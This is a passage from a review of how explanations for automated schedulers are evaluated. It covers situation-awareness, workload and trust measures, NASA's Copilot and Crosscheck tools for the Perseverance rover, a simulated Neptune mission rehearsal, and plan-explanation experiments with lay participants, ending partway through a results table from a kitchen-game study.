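Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) names it and warranted trust as the two central aspects of effective oversight. For an operator, situation awareness includes knowing which interventions are still possible.

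The best-known measure is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Mica Endsley developed in the 1980s for research on aircraft cockpits. The experimenter freezes a simulation at a moment participants cannot predict, blanks the screens and asks questions. A satellite operator might have to say how much storage is free, which images are at risk if the next ground contact fails, and whether the storage will be full by the following pass. The experimenter then compares the answers with the simulator's record.

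The method can penalise people for forgetting details they could quickly look up. The questions can also change what participants do. Someone who has answered a question about storage will probably watch the storage more closely, so the questions should vary. Freezing makes most sense for people who monitor a spacecraft while it carries out a schedule. A planner working on next week's schedule has nothing moving on the screen, so a freeze would mainly test their memory of the display.

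Workload matters because an explanation takes time and attention to read. The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) has people rate a task from 0 to 100 on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. In the full version, they also compare the six factors in pairs and say which contributed more to the workload. There are 15 pairs, and a factor's weight is the number of times they chose it:

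workload = sum of (rating × weight) / 15

Many researchers skip the comparisons and average the six ratings.

A lower workload score isn't always an improvement. An explanation may reduce the workload by doing part of the analysis, or by reassuring people so much that they accept schedules without checking them. The performance rating, on which a low number means success, is only the person's own opinion, so it cannot replace a count of faults repaired.

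### Satisfaction with explanations

Stated value is how helpful, satisfying or trustworthy people say an explanation is. The usual questionnaire is the explanation satisfaction scale of Hoffman and colleagues. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023) contains the revised version, in which people rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree with seven statements. These cover whether they know how the system works and whether the explanation is satisfying, is detailed enough, seems complete, tells them how to use the system, serves their goals and shows how accurate the system is.

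The evidence for the scale is thinner than its wide use suggests. Hoffman and colleagues had 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers judge which statements were essential or useful. They report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86, which means that people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others. To see whether the scale could separate good explanations from bad ones, they asked eight volunteers to rate explanations of things such as cruise control. The good versions averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant at the usual level. (The published test statistic, 0.455, doesn't match its reported probability of less than 0.08, and is probably a misprint for 4.55.)

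The bad versions were also very bad, with sparse content, irrelevant details and false statements. A scheduling explanation is more likely to fail by being true but incomplete, like "A conflicts with B". An operator can say whether this explanation seems complete but cannot know whether it is. *Measures for explainable AI* concedes that people may feel satisfied when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed.

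Comparing ratings from groups with and without an explanation can show whether it changes people's opinion of a tool, but doesn't measure whether it helps them use the tool better. Shelat, Homer and colleagues, in *Multidimensional usability assessment in spaceflight analog missions*, collected ratings from 32 people who spent 45 days in a simulated spacecraft and scheduled some of their own work with a NASA tool. Half had visual aids that showed where an activity would break a constraint and suggested how to fix violations. On a general usability scale from 0 to 100, the tool's average rating was 88 with the aids and 82 without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. On a more detailed questionnaire, the aids significantly improved ratings for efficiency and dependability. Shelat and colleagues write that a full assessment also needs objective measures of scheduling performance.

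Satisfaction is still worth measuring, partly because low ratings can be a sign of confusing wording. Researchers should measure it separately from trust in the scheduler, as *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) does with a scale for each. An explanation that reveals a bad estimate might satisfy an operator but lower their trust in the scheduler.

### Trust as people state it and as they show it

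Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, and reliance is behaviour, which they can observe. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the trust questionnaire used most often in AI research. It has seven statements about trust and five about distrust, and many researchers reverse the distrust ratings and combine all 12 into one score. The answers of 1,485 people fitted better with trust and distrust as two separate things, so they did not support the combined score.

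Researchers should report trust and distrust scores separately, because combining them hides useful information. Suppose one operator rates every trust and distrust statement 6 out of 7, and another rates them all 4. With the distrust ratings reversed, their combined scores are 4.3 and 4.0, although the first operator has strong reasons both for and against relying on the scheduler and the second has no strong opinion.

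Stated trust is only a rough guide to what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI system followed its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so stated reliance accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. People who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to say they relied on the system less.

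Behaviour can also be a misleading measure of trust. An operator with ten minutes left before an uplink may accept a schedule without trusting it, because there is no time to do anything else. Another may trust the scheduler and still override it after a customer calls to cancel an order. Brief interviews about particular overrides can help separate such cases.

Whether the scheduler deserves the trust matters more. The trust scale in *Measures for explainable AI* includes the statement that the user can count on the tool "to be correct all the time". If 5 of 20 schedules are faulty, a well-informed operator should disagree, and an explanation that led the operator to agree would have made matters worse. Scharowski and colleagues write that trust should match a system's trustworthiness, and that distrust of an untrustworthy system is justified. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*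 (2021) holds that explanations should raise trust only where the trust is justified.

Suppose an explanation is so reassuring that operators accept all 20 schedules. If all 20 were sound, this would be a gain, because operators would no longer waste effort or lower the schedule score by making needless changes. If five were faulty, operators would also stop making the two corrections they would have made without the explanation. Trust would rise by the same amount either way, so researchers couldn't distinguish the two cases from a questionnaire at the end of the study.

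Researchers could ask operators to rate their trust after each schedule. Hoffman and colleagues recommend repeated measurement because trust changes with experience, and a person may trust a system for some tasks but not others. In a study with 15 sound schedules and five seeded with faults, researchers can compare the ratings for the two groups. If an explanation raises both ratings by one point, it has made operators more trusting in general. If it raises the ratings for sound schedules and lowers them for faulty ones, it has helped operators see which schedules to trust, though researchers would still have to check whether operators went on to correct the faults.

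## Evidence from space missions: tools in use and rehearsals with operators

NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars on 18 February 2021. By March, its planners were using an automated scheduler called Copilot in daily operations, together with Crosscheck, which explains why Copilot left an activity out. Researchers from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates Perseverance, have also interviewed and observed the rover's planners and rehearsed a future mission with JPL staff.

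### How Copilot places activities

Planners enter activities and constraints in a web-based tool called COCPIT and then run Copilot. Copilot takes the activities one at a time, in order of priority, and tries to find a start time for each in two phases (Yelamanchili, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020, *Ground-Based Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover*).

In the first phase, Copilot calculates when each constraint on the activity would be satisfied. The constraints include the planner's time window, other activities that must come first, equipment that only one activity can use at a time, the required state of the rover (such as having its drill stowed) and the kinds of radio contact the activity may overlap with. Copilot then looks for times that satisfy all the constraints.

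In the second phase, Copilot accounts for power and heat. The rover's nuclear power source runs constantly but supplies less power than the rover uses when its computer is on, so the battery recharges only while the rover sleeps. Copilot therefore has to add wake-ups and shutdowns around the activity, and each period of sleep or waking has a minimum length. It also has to schedule heaters, which must run longer at colder times of day. If these additions would drain the battery too far, exceed the power limit or run a heater outside its permitted hours, Copilot tries a different time for the activity. If no time works, it leaves the activity out of the schedule.

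Some requests normally go unscheduled on an oversubscribed satellite, but Agrawal and colleagues treat every activity that the rover's planners submit as mandatory. Whenever the scheduler leaves one out, somebody therefore has to answer a why-not question before the plan goes to Mars.

### How Crosscheck explains a failure

Crosscheck first finds which higher-priority activity took the failed activity's last possible place. Suppose an imaging activity fails with 15 activities ahead of it in priority. Crosscheck reruns the scheduler with only the first 7 of them, followed by the imaging. The imaging fits, so Crosscheck tries the first 11. The imaging no longer fits, so Crosscheck tries 9 and then 10, and it fits both times. The eleventh activity therefore took the last place, and Crosscheck presents it as the activity in direct conflict. Four runs are enough because each one halves the number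 of possibilities.

This method assumes that once an activity loses its place, it cannot regain it as the scheduler adds more activities, which isn't always true. If the imaging requires a stowed drill, and the activity that stows the drill is not yet in the partial plan, the imaging will fail for a reason that doesn't exist in the full plan. Crosscheck therefore ignores such a requirement until the partial plan contains every higher-priority activity that could meet it.

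Crosscheck then looks for the constraints that clash at that point. Suppose the planner wants an hour of imaging done between 10:00 and 12:00. The imaging has to follow a drive that ends at 11:00 and finish before a transmission at 14:00, but another activity is using the camera mast from 11:00 to 12:00.

| Constraints considered | Times that remain |
|---|---|
| Planner's window | 10:00 to 12:00 |
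| After the drive, before the transmission | 11:00 to 14:00 |
| Mast free | before 11:00 or after 12:00 |
| Window and drive | 11:00 to 12:00 |
| Window and mast | 10:00 to 11:00 |
| Drive and mast | 12:00 to 14:00 |
| All three | none |

Any two of these constraints leave room for the imaging, but all three together do not, so they form a minimal conflict. Crosscheck tests the constraints one at a time, then in pairs, then in threes, and stops at the first size that produces a conflict. In realistic plans, Agrawal and colleagues never needed to test more than three constraints together.

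Stopping there can produce a partial diagnosis. If two of the imaging's constraints also conflicted with each other, Crosscheck would report that pair first, and would report the conflict among three only after the planner had resolved the pair. An energy shortage would appear later still, because Copilot checks energy only after finding a time that satisfies the other constraints.

Planners can repair the failure by changing the constraints on the imaging, on the eleventh activity, or on any of the ten that Copilot placed before it. Changing the last four of the 15 would not help, because the imaging already had no place left in the schedule when Copilot reached them. If the problem is that nothing in the plan produces a required state, such as a stowed drill, planners can add an activity that does.

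Some of these repairs have been described but not implemented. In one of Yelamanchili and colleagues' examples, an activity clashes with a radio contact. Planners cannot feasibly move the contact or change the rule about what the rover may do during it, so they have to change the activity's time window. Crosscheck shows which constraints clash, but in 2020 explicit suggestions for changing them were still future work.

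The developers were not always consistent about what planners would do. Both of their papers discuss an activity whose dependency on another activity conflicts with its time window and with the equipment it needs. Agrawal and colleagues thought a planner probably could not remove the dependency, and suggested changing the other activity instead. Yelamanchili and colleagues, a larger team that included Agrawal and both colleagues, expected a planner to change or remove it. Since people who know the tool this well gave different answers about the likely repair, it can't be assumed that users will choose the best one.

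An energy shortage often has no single cause, so Crosscheck lists the activities that used energy up to a chosen time, largest first. In one example from Agrawal and colleagues, warming up the arm and the driving mechanism accounts for about 92% of the energy listed, so a planner who looked for savings only among the science activities would miss almost all of it.

The energy list could also contain false causes. If the battery was full at noon, nothing the rover did in the morning explains a shortage at three o'clock, but Crosscheck still listed the morning's activities. A planner could cancel one of them without reducing the shortage. Agrawal and colleagues found this flaw and planned to fix it. A correction test like Khan's would also expose it.

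### What the rover's planners made of it

Most of the evidence on users comes from before landing. Agrawal and colleagues held weekly sessions in which the mission's science planners created plans, ran Copilot and diagnosed failures with Crosscheck. They describe the feedback as positive and report that in most cases users could clearly tell from the short failure notes alone what to change. Some users did not know terms such as "valid intervals", and nobody could follow the whole display without knowing how Copilot works, for example that it schedules in order of priority. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that new users would need more training.

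These planners were the right people to study, and they did a realistic task week after week, which is not true of most studies of explanations. But Agrawal and colleagues do not give the number of users or failures, or describe any planners who diagnosed failures without Crosscheck. Also, once a note names the clashing constraints, it is largely clear what to change. It would be more informative to know whether the planners' repairs worked at the first attempt, and what else they gave up to schedule the activity.

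Both teams call trust essential, and both present Crosscheck as a way to build it. Neither reports having measured it.

The tools went into daily use. Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues (2021) report in *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* that Copilot was scheduling the rover's sleep and heating, with Crosscheck available to explain failures. Two years later, Castano and colleagues still included both in a survey of tools for planning and analysis on NASA missions. A mission team under time pressure would probably not keep a tool that hindered its work, so this is some evidence that the tools are practical. It is weaker evidence that the explanations help, because the team needed Copilot's output whether or not anyone read Crosscheck's explanations.

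*COCPIT*, by Deliz, Connell and colleagues, reports that at the beginning of the mission, planners fixed each main block of activities to an exact time. Copilot checked that these times broke no rules and added the heating and sleep. If an activity failed, the explanation described what was wrong with a time the planners had chosen themselves. Correcting such a time is a different task from correcting a schedule that software has composed. Copilot would compose more of the schedule if planners gave it a range of allowed times, which COCPIT also supports.

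COCPIT checks the timing constraints while people edit the plan and warns them if, for example, a longer drive leaves no room for the images that must follow it. Planners may therefore resolve many conflicts before they run Copilot, and a simple count of failures would not separate the effect of these warnings from that of Crosscheck.

Good explanations may help most by making planning faster. Deliz and colleagues write that a shorter planning shift lets the team wait for more data from the rover before it starts, so the rover can do more each day. Records of how many attempts planners need to schedule everything would help test this. But comparing the scheduling failures where planners opened Crosscheck with those where they didn't would be misleading, because they probably open it for the harder ones.

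Perseverance can also run a scheduler on board. Yelamanchili and colleagues reported in 2021 that this version was still in development. It is meant to use the time and energy left over when activities finish early. Deliz and colleagues point out that people will then have no chance to review the final schedule before the rover carries it out. Planners will have to make their corrections in advance, to the goals and constraints, and Copilot can help by simulating what the rover might do. Agrawal and colleagues expected that Crosscheck could also analyse a record of the rover's actions and explain why an activity did not happen.

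### How planners explain plans to one another

In *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up*, Chan, Argueta and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten people who worked on the Curiosity rover, six of whom had also worked on Perseverance. They wanted to learn how people might convey their intentions to a more autonomous rover. The interviews totaled about ten hours. The researchers sorted the answers by theme and kept the patterns that several people had described.

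They found that much of the work consists of explaining. Some people update colleagues when plans change, some translate between scientists and engineers, and some point out limits or narrow down the options. One of them said, "you provide people with a set of choices". Another gives some colleagues only the facts and gives others an opinion on the right decision. The team created several of these coordinating roles months after operations began, once it saw the need for them.

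Statements about translating between teams and finding compromises made up 40% of the quotations, the largest share. This figure doesn't show how much of their time planners spend this way, since seven of the ten interviewees had coordinating roles and the questions were about planning and negotiation.

Chan and colleagues found that rover planners often do not know at the start exactly what they want. They begin with rough ideas of what the rover could observe and how much power it will have, and their wishes become more precise as they compare possible plans and negotiate. The paper contrasts this with the common assumption in research on automated planning that people can state their goals completely beforehand. Tests that use seeded faults or schedule scores depend on that assumption, because they require a right answer that is fixed before the study. A planner who learns why an observation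 failed may decide that it was not worth having, and an experiment could wrongly count that decision as a failure to repair the schedule.

The study's subtitle refers to "operational trust", but the researchers did not measure trust. They argue that operators will trust a system more if it analyses risks accurately, communicates them clearly and takes the wider mission into account. This is a reasonable proposal for designers, but the interviews did not test it.

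The same group then observed the Perseverance team at work for five Martian days, about two years after operations began (Chan, Kim and colleagues, 2024, *Soft Skills for Hard Missions*). Five observers, working in pairs, wrote down what people said about planning decisions and recorded 1,085 behaviours by about 45 people. They discarded the irrelevant ones and sorted the remaining 585 into 19 types.

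One type of behaviour, called the "Black Box Opener", is explaining how a particular machine or algorithm works. It covers spacecraft, instruments and data models as well as the planning tools, so it cannot show how much explaining Copilot needed. The largest group of behaviours, at 39%, consisted of ways to keep the team focused on making its decisions in time. Such a team would be unlikely to use an explanation that took ten minutes to read, however good it was.

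Neither study tested an explanation tool, but both show that a planner without Crosscheck may still get an explanation from somebody nearby who knows why the activity failed. An experiment that tests people individually may therefore overstate what the tool would add to a real team. It could also miss the benefit of one person reading the explanation and passing it on to everybody else.

### A rehearsal for a mission to Neptune

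A JPL project drew on earlier work on Copilot, COCPIT and Crosscheck to prepare tools for more distant spacecraft with schedulers on board. In 2022, Castano and colleagues reported a three-day rehearsal of an imaginary mission to Neptune and its moon Triton. They wanted to know how scientists would react to conflicts that were probable but not certain, whether operators would accept a plan whose exact outcome nobody could predict, and whether operators would feel confident working out afterwards what the spacecraft had done.

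Two of the six participants, a scientist and the autonomy engineer, belonged to the research team and already knew the scenario. The other four came from JPL missions: a scientist, an instrument engineer, a mission planner and a data management engineer.

On the first day, the participants learned that the spacecraft had seen an unexpected plume, a jet of material rising from Triton's surface. Observing it again would conflict with the existing plan, and it might be gone by the next flyby. With guidance from the researchers, they wrote a plan to photograph the plume only if the spacecraft's own software detected it again. On the second day, they studied detailed simulations and approved the plan. On the third, they analysed what the spacecraft had done. It had found and photographed the plume, but the researchers had also made its camera reset, so of the features in the original plan it captured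 only the lower-priority one.

The tools were click-through prototypes, which are screens that respond in prepared ways, and a facilitator operated them at the participants' request. The designs included warnings about goals that failed to schedule, likely reasons for the failures, a few recommendations for improving the plan, and messages describing decisions made on board. But the researchers had left the tools for automated explanation and advice in planning to future work. The rehearsal therefore tested how people use such displays. It did not test whether software can produce true explanations for them, or whether people could operate the tools without help. (A list of the project's publications from JPL includes a 2023 workshop paper on outcome prediction and explainability, so work on the subject continued.)

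#### Timelines, clusters and a 2% chance

The participants worked mostly with the timeline, which shows when each activity takes place, and less with the task network, a diagram of how the goals depend on one another. The researchers suspect that the task network would become more useful with more complicated plans. The autonomy engineer did almost all of the analysis with the timeline and the short warning and error messages, and compared the messages with the resource graphs to see whether they made sense. Treating explanations as claims to check against the data seems sensible, but the engineer was one of the two participants from the research team, and other operators may check less.

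For the detailed predictions, the tools grouped the results of 10,000 simulated flights into clusters of similar outcomes. Participants began with the overall summary to see where a plan came close to a limit, then opened clusters to see why. After the flight, they compared the predicted behaviour with what had happened, much as analysts do on today's missions. One engineer pointed out that if some data never arrived, the clusters could still suggest what the onboard scheduler had chosen. However, if the spacecraft did something that none of the simulations covered, the closest cluster could be a convincing but wrong explanation.

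The scientists spent the first day arguing about which observations to give up, believing that the spacecraft could not make all of them. They were surprised when the detailed simulations then showed a 2% chance that it could. One scientist feared that on a real mission a month of such debate could turn out to be "a lot of arguments and drama for nothing".

The early preview could not have shown this outcome because it covered only the most likely scenario. Just 150 random simulations, rather than 10,000, would have had about a 95% chance of showing this 2% outcome at least once. Castano and colleagues planned to bring more detailed predictions into the early discussions. It is less clear that this would improve the plans, since scientists might also spend a month debating an outcome with a 2% chance.

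The probabilities also affected the negotiation when adding one observation lowered the chance of success of another scientist's observation from almost 100% to 70%. That scientist felt that the observation had been compromised, although it was still likely to succeed, and the group discussed ways to relax the plan without using the autonomy. Some scientists also called the predictions somewhat arbitrary, because they depend on models of places that people know little about. The researchers did not score the plans, so nobody can tell whether seeing the probabilities improved the plans.

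#### Trust after the camera reset

Castano and colleagues added the camera reset to evaluate the operators' trust in the spacecraft, but their published findings do not report how the operators reacted to it. Even a clear reaction would have been hard to interpret, because the reset came from the camera and the scheduler could only work with the remaining time. An operator who lost trust in the scheduler because of the missing picture might have been blaming the wrong component. To learn whether operators trust the scheduler when they should, the researchers would also have needed a case in which the scheduler was at fault.

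#### What six people can reveal

The usual argument for such small studies is that they find most of the common problems. If a problem affects a share p of users, the chance that at least one of n participants runs into it is:

chance of seeing the problem = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A problem that affects 30% of users has a 0.88 probability of appearing at least once among six people, and a 0.76 probability among the four who were not on the research team. For a problem that affects 10% of users, the probabilities are 0.47 and 0.34.

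Even these figures are optimistic for a rehearsal like this one. The formula holds only if every participant has an independent chance of meeting the problem, but here six people with different jobs worked as one team, and a facilitator operated the screens. If only a data management engineer would run into a certain problem, the study had only one chance to find it. The facilitator would also have hidden some problems, such as a button that operators can't find.

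A single participant can still be enough to establish a defect. The complaint about the 2% outcome is convincing because anybody can see that the early screens left it out. Showing that the tools improve performance requires a comparison with operators working without them, but everybody in the rehearsal had the prototypes. Participants reportedly "in general successfully used the tools", but they may have performed much better, no better, or even worse than they would have with the tools they already had.

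In 2023, Castano and colleagues described a multi-day simulation with spacecraft operators on the same imaginary mission, this time mentioning several flybys. They do not make clear whether this was a new study or the earlier rehearsal. They write that it "largely validated" the tools and that operators could "confidently interpret the autonomy's decisions", but they give no number of participants and no comparison, and refer to another paper for the details. Operators' confidence also does not show that their interpretations were correct. An operator could be confident that the scheduler had dropped an observation for lack of power when the cause was a camera fault. Only a comparison with the simulator's record would reveal the mistake.

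### Crews who schedule their own time

COCPIT grew out of Playbook, a scheduling tool from NASA's Ames Research Center. Deliz and colleagues report that Playbook has also been used for astronauts' schedules and for studies of crew autonomy in mission analogues, which are simulated missions on Earth. On a distant mission, astronauts would have to schedule more of their own work, and most of them are not expert schedulers.

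Unlike the rover sessions and the rehearsal, the 45-day analogue study by Shelat and colleagues had a comparison group, which worked without the visual aids. But the study compared usability ratings, and the aids combined explanation with advice, so either could have produced the improved ratings. Researchers could check whether the aids also improved the schedules by counting the broken constraints in each group's plans.

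## Experiments with lay participants on plan explanations

Online experiments can include the comparison group that the Perseverance sessions and the Neptune rehearsal lacked, since researchers can recruit a hundred or more lay participants for a few pounds each. Most of these experiments use an automated planner, a program that works out which actions will achieve a set of goals. Like operators, the participants cannot achieve every goal, so they have to decide which ones to give up.

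### Telling people what they would have to forgo

In *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (2022), Eifler, Brandao and colleagues tested explanations of conflicts between goals on three tasks. In the transport task, two trucks with limited fuel deliver five packages. In the family task, a parent has to fit errands and relatives' activities into one afternoon. In the rover task, a Mars rover with limited energy and time takes pictures and soil samples and sends the data to a relay satellite.

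Each task had between 13 and 15 goals, such as delivering a certain package, avoiding a certain road or going shopping before doing sports. The researchers gave each goal a fixed number of points, and the schedule score was the total for the goals a plan achieved. Participants earned £5 plus a bonus of up to £2.50 that rose with their score. *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, by Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, reports an earlier version of the study with 40 runs per task and lists bonuses of £1.50 for reaching 60% of the highest possible score, £2.00 for 80% and £2.50 for 100%.

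A participant ticked the goals the plan had to achieve. The planner then looked for any plan that achieved those goals, ignoring the points, and the screen showed which goals the plan met and which it missed. The participant could tick a different set and try again, for up to 30 minutes.

Half the participants could also ask why a plan left out a goal. If a plan could have achieved that goal along with the ticked ones, the tool reported this. Otherwise, it answered "because then you would have to forgo q". When no plan could achieve all the ticked goals, they could ask why, and the tool listed the sets of goals that conflicted.

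The researchers had computed the task's minimal conflicts in advance and drew the answers from them. Each answer covered every conflict between the missing goal and the goals in the current plan. In the storage example, someone who asked for A would learn that B and C each conflicted with it, and so would not drop only B.

The other participants had the same tool without the questions. They could tick a combination of goals and see whether a plan existed, so they could discover the same conflicts by trial and error. The experiment therefore tested whether explanations helped people more than spending the same time on trial and error.

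Each task had 100 runs, 50 with explanations and 50 without, where a run is one person's attempt at one task. The researchers tracked each person's best score so far throughout the 30 minutes and compared the two groups' averages using p-values. A p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the one observed if the explanations had no effect. Researchers usually call a difference significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

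| | Transport | Family | Rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 15 | 13 | 14 |
| Minimal conflicts | 37 | 25 | 102 |
| p-value after 9 minutes | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| p-value after 18 minutes | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| p-value after 30 minutes | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| Rated helpfulness of the explanations | about 6 of 7 | about 6 of 7 | about 6 of 7 |

In the family task, the group with explanations was significantly ahead throughout. In the transport task, both groups improved at a similar pace at first, but the group without explanations slowed down sooner, and the difference was significant from 15 minutes on. In the rover task, the group with explanations improved faster at first, but the other group caught up, and the small remaining difference could easily be due to chance.

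People rated the explanations as equally helpful in all three tasks, even though their measured value was much less certain in the rover task. People with explanations also tended to be more satisfied with their scores, but only one of Eifler and colleagues' four comparisons of satisfaction was significant.

The p-values do not show how large the benefits were. Eifler and colleagues present the averages only as curves on a graph, so it is hard to say how many points an explanation added.

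#### Why the rover task was different

Eifler and colleagues think experience with the tool mattered more in the rover task, which had the most conflicts and combined limited resources with fixed time windows. They invited participants back for each new task, always in the same order, with the rover task last. Among participants who received explanations, those who had used the tool before did better on the rover task than newcomers.

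Returning participants with explanations also led those without by a wider margin than in the full sample. But the p-value for this difference was 0.40 after 30 minutes, so the data do not show that explanations help experienced users with this task. People who return for a second or third task may also be more capable or interested than those who don't, so practice may not explain their better scores.

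The type of conflict might also explain the result. Eifler and colleagues considered conflicts between only two goals easy to find and remember, so they tried to design tasks with larger ones. The earlier version lists 22 two-goal conflicts in the rover task, 3 in the family task and none in the transport task. If people in the rover task could find many of the conflicts themselves, the explanations had less to add. (The counts in that version do not add up to its totals, so they may contain errors.)

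#### The people left out of the comparison

The results for the transport and family tasks are less secure than the p-values suggest. Eifler and colleagues randomly assigned people to the two groups, but then removed anyone in the explanation group who had not asked a question. They could not apply the same exclusion to the other group, because its members had no way to ask questions.

This can create a difference between the groups even when the explanations have no effect. Suppose each group has 60 people, of whom 50 work hard and average 80% of the highest possible score, and 10 make little effort and average 50%. Both groups then average 75%. But the 10 people who make little effort also don't ask questions. Once the researchers remove them from the explanation group, its average rises to 80%, while the other group stays at 75%.

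The real bias may be smaller, because the researchers also removed people from both groups who had not seriously attempted the task. It could even be in the opposite direction, if some people asked no questions because they were doing well without them. Eifler and colleagues report a dropout rate of 25% among first-time users and none among returning ones, but do not say how many of the dropouts were excluded only because they asked no questions. Comparing all participants in their randomly assigned groups would have avoided the problem.

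The three tasks are also not three independent tests. The 300 runs came from 195 people, each of whom stayed in the same group for every task. If the explanation group happened to include more able people, it would have had an advantage in all three. (Eifler and colleagues also write that about 75% of the participants did two tasks and 50% did all three, but this would make more than 400 runs.)

Excluding one participant had already made a large difference in a pilot study. In *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, Eifler and Hoffmann (2020) gave a small transport task to six planning researchers at Saarland University who already knew this kind of explanation. The three who could ask questions all reached 9 of 14 possible points, after an average of 6.3 rounds of planning. Of the three who couldn't, one gave up after five rounds, and the other two used all ten rounds and averaged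 8.5 points.

Eifler and Hoffmann left out the person who gave up. Including that person lowers the average without explanations to 7.3 and raises the advantage of explanations from 0.5 points to 1.7. With only three people per group, neither estimate of the advantage is reliable, and Eifler and Hoffmann call the study preliminary. The three people who received explanations rated them 3.66 out of 5 for helpfulness on average.

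### Conversation compared with fixed templates

Fouilhé and colleagues compared their two kinds of explanation on a harder version of the family task, which had 19 goals and 224 minimal conflicts, and gave participants 15 minutes.

One group of 65 people chose questions from a fixed list and received templated answers. The other 66 could type their own questions or choose from a few that a language model suggested. The model translated each question into a form the explanation program could process, then put the program's answer into everyday language. The same program computed the conflicts for both groups. Participants earned £4.20 plus up to £5, depending on their best score.

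All 19 goals together were worth 37 points, but no plan could achieve them all. The best plan, worth 27, gave up six goals, including a drink with friends, one of the five goals worth the maximum of 3 points. A participant who began by ticking all the 3-point goals would therefore have had to drop one of them to reach 27. In Eifler and colleagues' study, 19% of the answers about strategy described starting with the most valuable goals.

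| | Conversation | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 66 | 65 |
| Average score (of 27) | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Standard deviation of the scores | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| People who reached 27 | 10 | 9 |
| Average time | 13.9 minutes | 14.0 minutes |
| Average number of questions asked | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The groups hardly differed in score or time, but the conversational group gave significantly higher ratings for how much the explanations had helped them improve their plans and made the task easier. As in the rover task, people's opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to their scores.

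#### What the scores can exclude

A difference that is not significant may still be real, so it is useful to work out which differences are compatible with the data. The averages differ by 0.3 points. The standard error, which measures how much this difference would typically vary by chance if other people had taken part, follows from the standard deviations and the group sizes:

standard error = √(4.3²/66 + 4.4²/65) ≈ 0.76

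95% interval = 0.3 ± 1.96 × 0.76 ≈ −1.2 to 1.8

The data therefore make it unlikely that conversation raised the average score by more than 1.8 points or lowered it by more than 1.2. Goals were worth 1 to 3 points, so conversation could have gained each person an average of one more 1-point goal, but probably not one more 2-point goal.

A difference of 1.8 points would be only 7% of the highest possible score, but more than a quarter of the 6.5 points by which people with templates fell short of that score on average. The study is therefore good evidence against a large benefit from conversation, but not against a moderate one. It would have needed about 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1 point.

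Errors by the language model could also have offset some of the benefit of conversation. Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 questions by hand and found that the model had interpreted 91 correctly, but they did not check whether its summaries of the conflicts were correct. If some summaries left out a conflict, people may have tried corrections that could not work, even if they found the conversation pleasant.

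#### Questions asked and points scored

In the conversational group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (correlation 0.33). Fouilhé and colleagues found no significant correlation in the template group (−0.16). They suggest that users who engage more with the conversational version perform better.

The correlation does not show that asking questions raised scores, because participants chose how many to ask. Those who cared more about the task or the bonus probably asked more questions and also tried harder, and they might have scored just as well with templates. Doing well may also have encouraged participants to keep asking. Even if the questions caused the whole correlation, they would account for only about 11% of the variation in scores.

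The comparison between the groups also casts doubt on the idea that asking questions raised scores. The correlation and the standard deviations imply that each additional question in the conversational group went with about 0.24 more points. If the questions had caused this, the average of 11.4 questions would have added about 2.7 points. By the same reasoning, the questions in the template group would have added nothing, so the conversational group should have led by well over 2 points. It led by only 0.3, and the upper end of the interval is 1.8. The estimate of 0.24 is uncertain, so this does not rule out a causal effect, but the randomised comparison does not support one.

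Researchers could test this idea directly by limiting some people, chosen at random, to five questions and allowing others twenty.

#### The missing group

The study cannot measure the value of explaining, because both groups had explanations. If people would have averaged 15 points without any, both kinds of explanation raised scores by more than 5 points, and the choice between them hardly matters. If they would have averaged 20.5, the templates had no effect on the average score. If they would have averaged 22, both kinds lowered scores, perhaps by taking up time that people could have used to try more combinations. The published scores are equally consistent with all three cases.

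Fouilhé and colleagues did not include a group without explanations because Eifler and colleagues had found explanations of goal conflicts to be better than none. But that finding was significant in only two of the three tasks, and removing participants may have distorted the comparison. The earlier family task also had 25 conflicts and a 30-minute limit, compared with 224 conflicts and 15 minutes in the later task. Explanations could help more in the harder task because people can find fewer of the conflicts themselves, or less because each answer may list more conflicts than anybody can use.

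Fouilhé and colleagues also removed people who never used the explanations. They could apply this rule to both groups because both had explanations. This is fairer than removing people from only one group, but it could still bias the comparison if one version discouraged more people from asking questions than the other.

### Tips in a kitchen game

*Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2021) included a group that received no help. The short tips it tested told people what to do without giving a reason, so the results are about advice rather than explanation in the strict sense. But the task was a real scheduling problem, and the experiments were much larger than those in the other studies.

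Participants ran a virtual kitchen that had to chop, cook and plate four burgers in as few time steps as possible. They assigned these jobs to a chef, a sous-chef and a server, who worked at different speeds. The chef needed 4 steps to cook a burger, the sous-chef 8 and the server 12, but participants learned this only by trying. When a worker was free, participants often had to decide whether to assign a job the worker was slow at or wait for a more suitable job.

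To find a tip, the researchers recorded how people played without help and trained a neural network to play well. They then searched for the simple rule that would most improve weaker players' results if they followed it. They compared this tip with no tip and with two others. One was the tip that earlier players had most often recommended from a list. The other came from a simpler program that looked for moves that were frequent in good play, regardless of how much they mattered.

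In the harder version of the game, 1,011 people played two rounds with all three workers. The chef then left, and they played four more rounds with the other two. The best possible result without the chef was 34 steps.

| Tip | Source | Part of the best strategy? | Average steps in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 37.82 |
| The server should cook twice | Neural network | yes | 37.14 |
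| The server should cook once | Earlier players | no | 37.62 |
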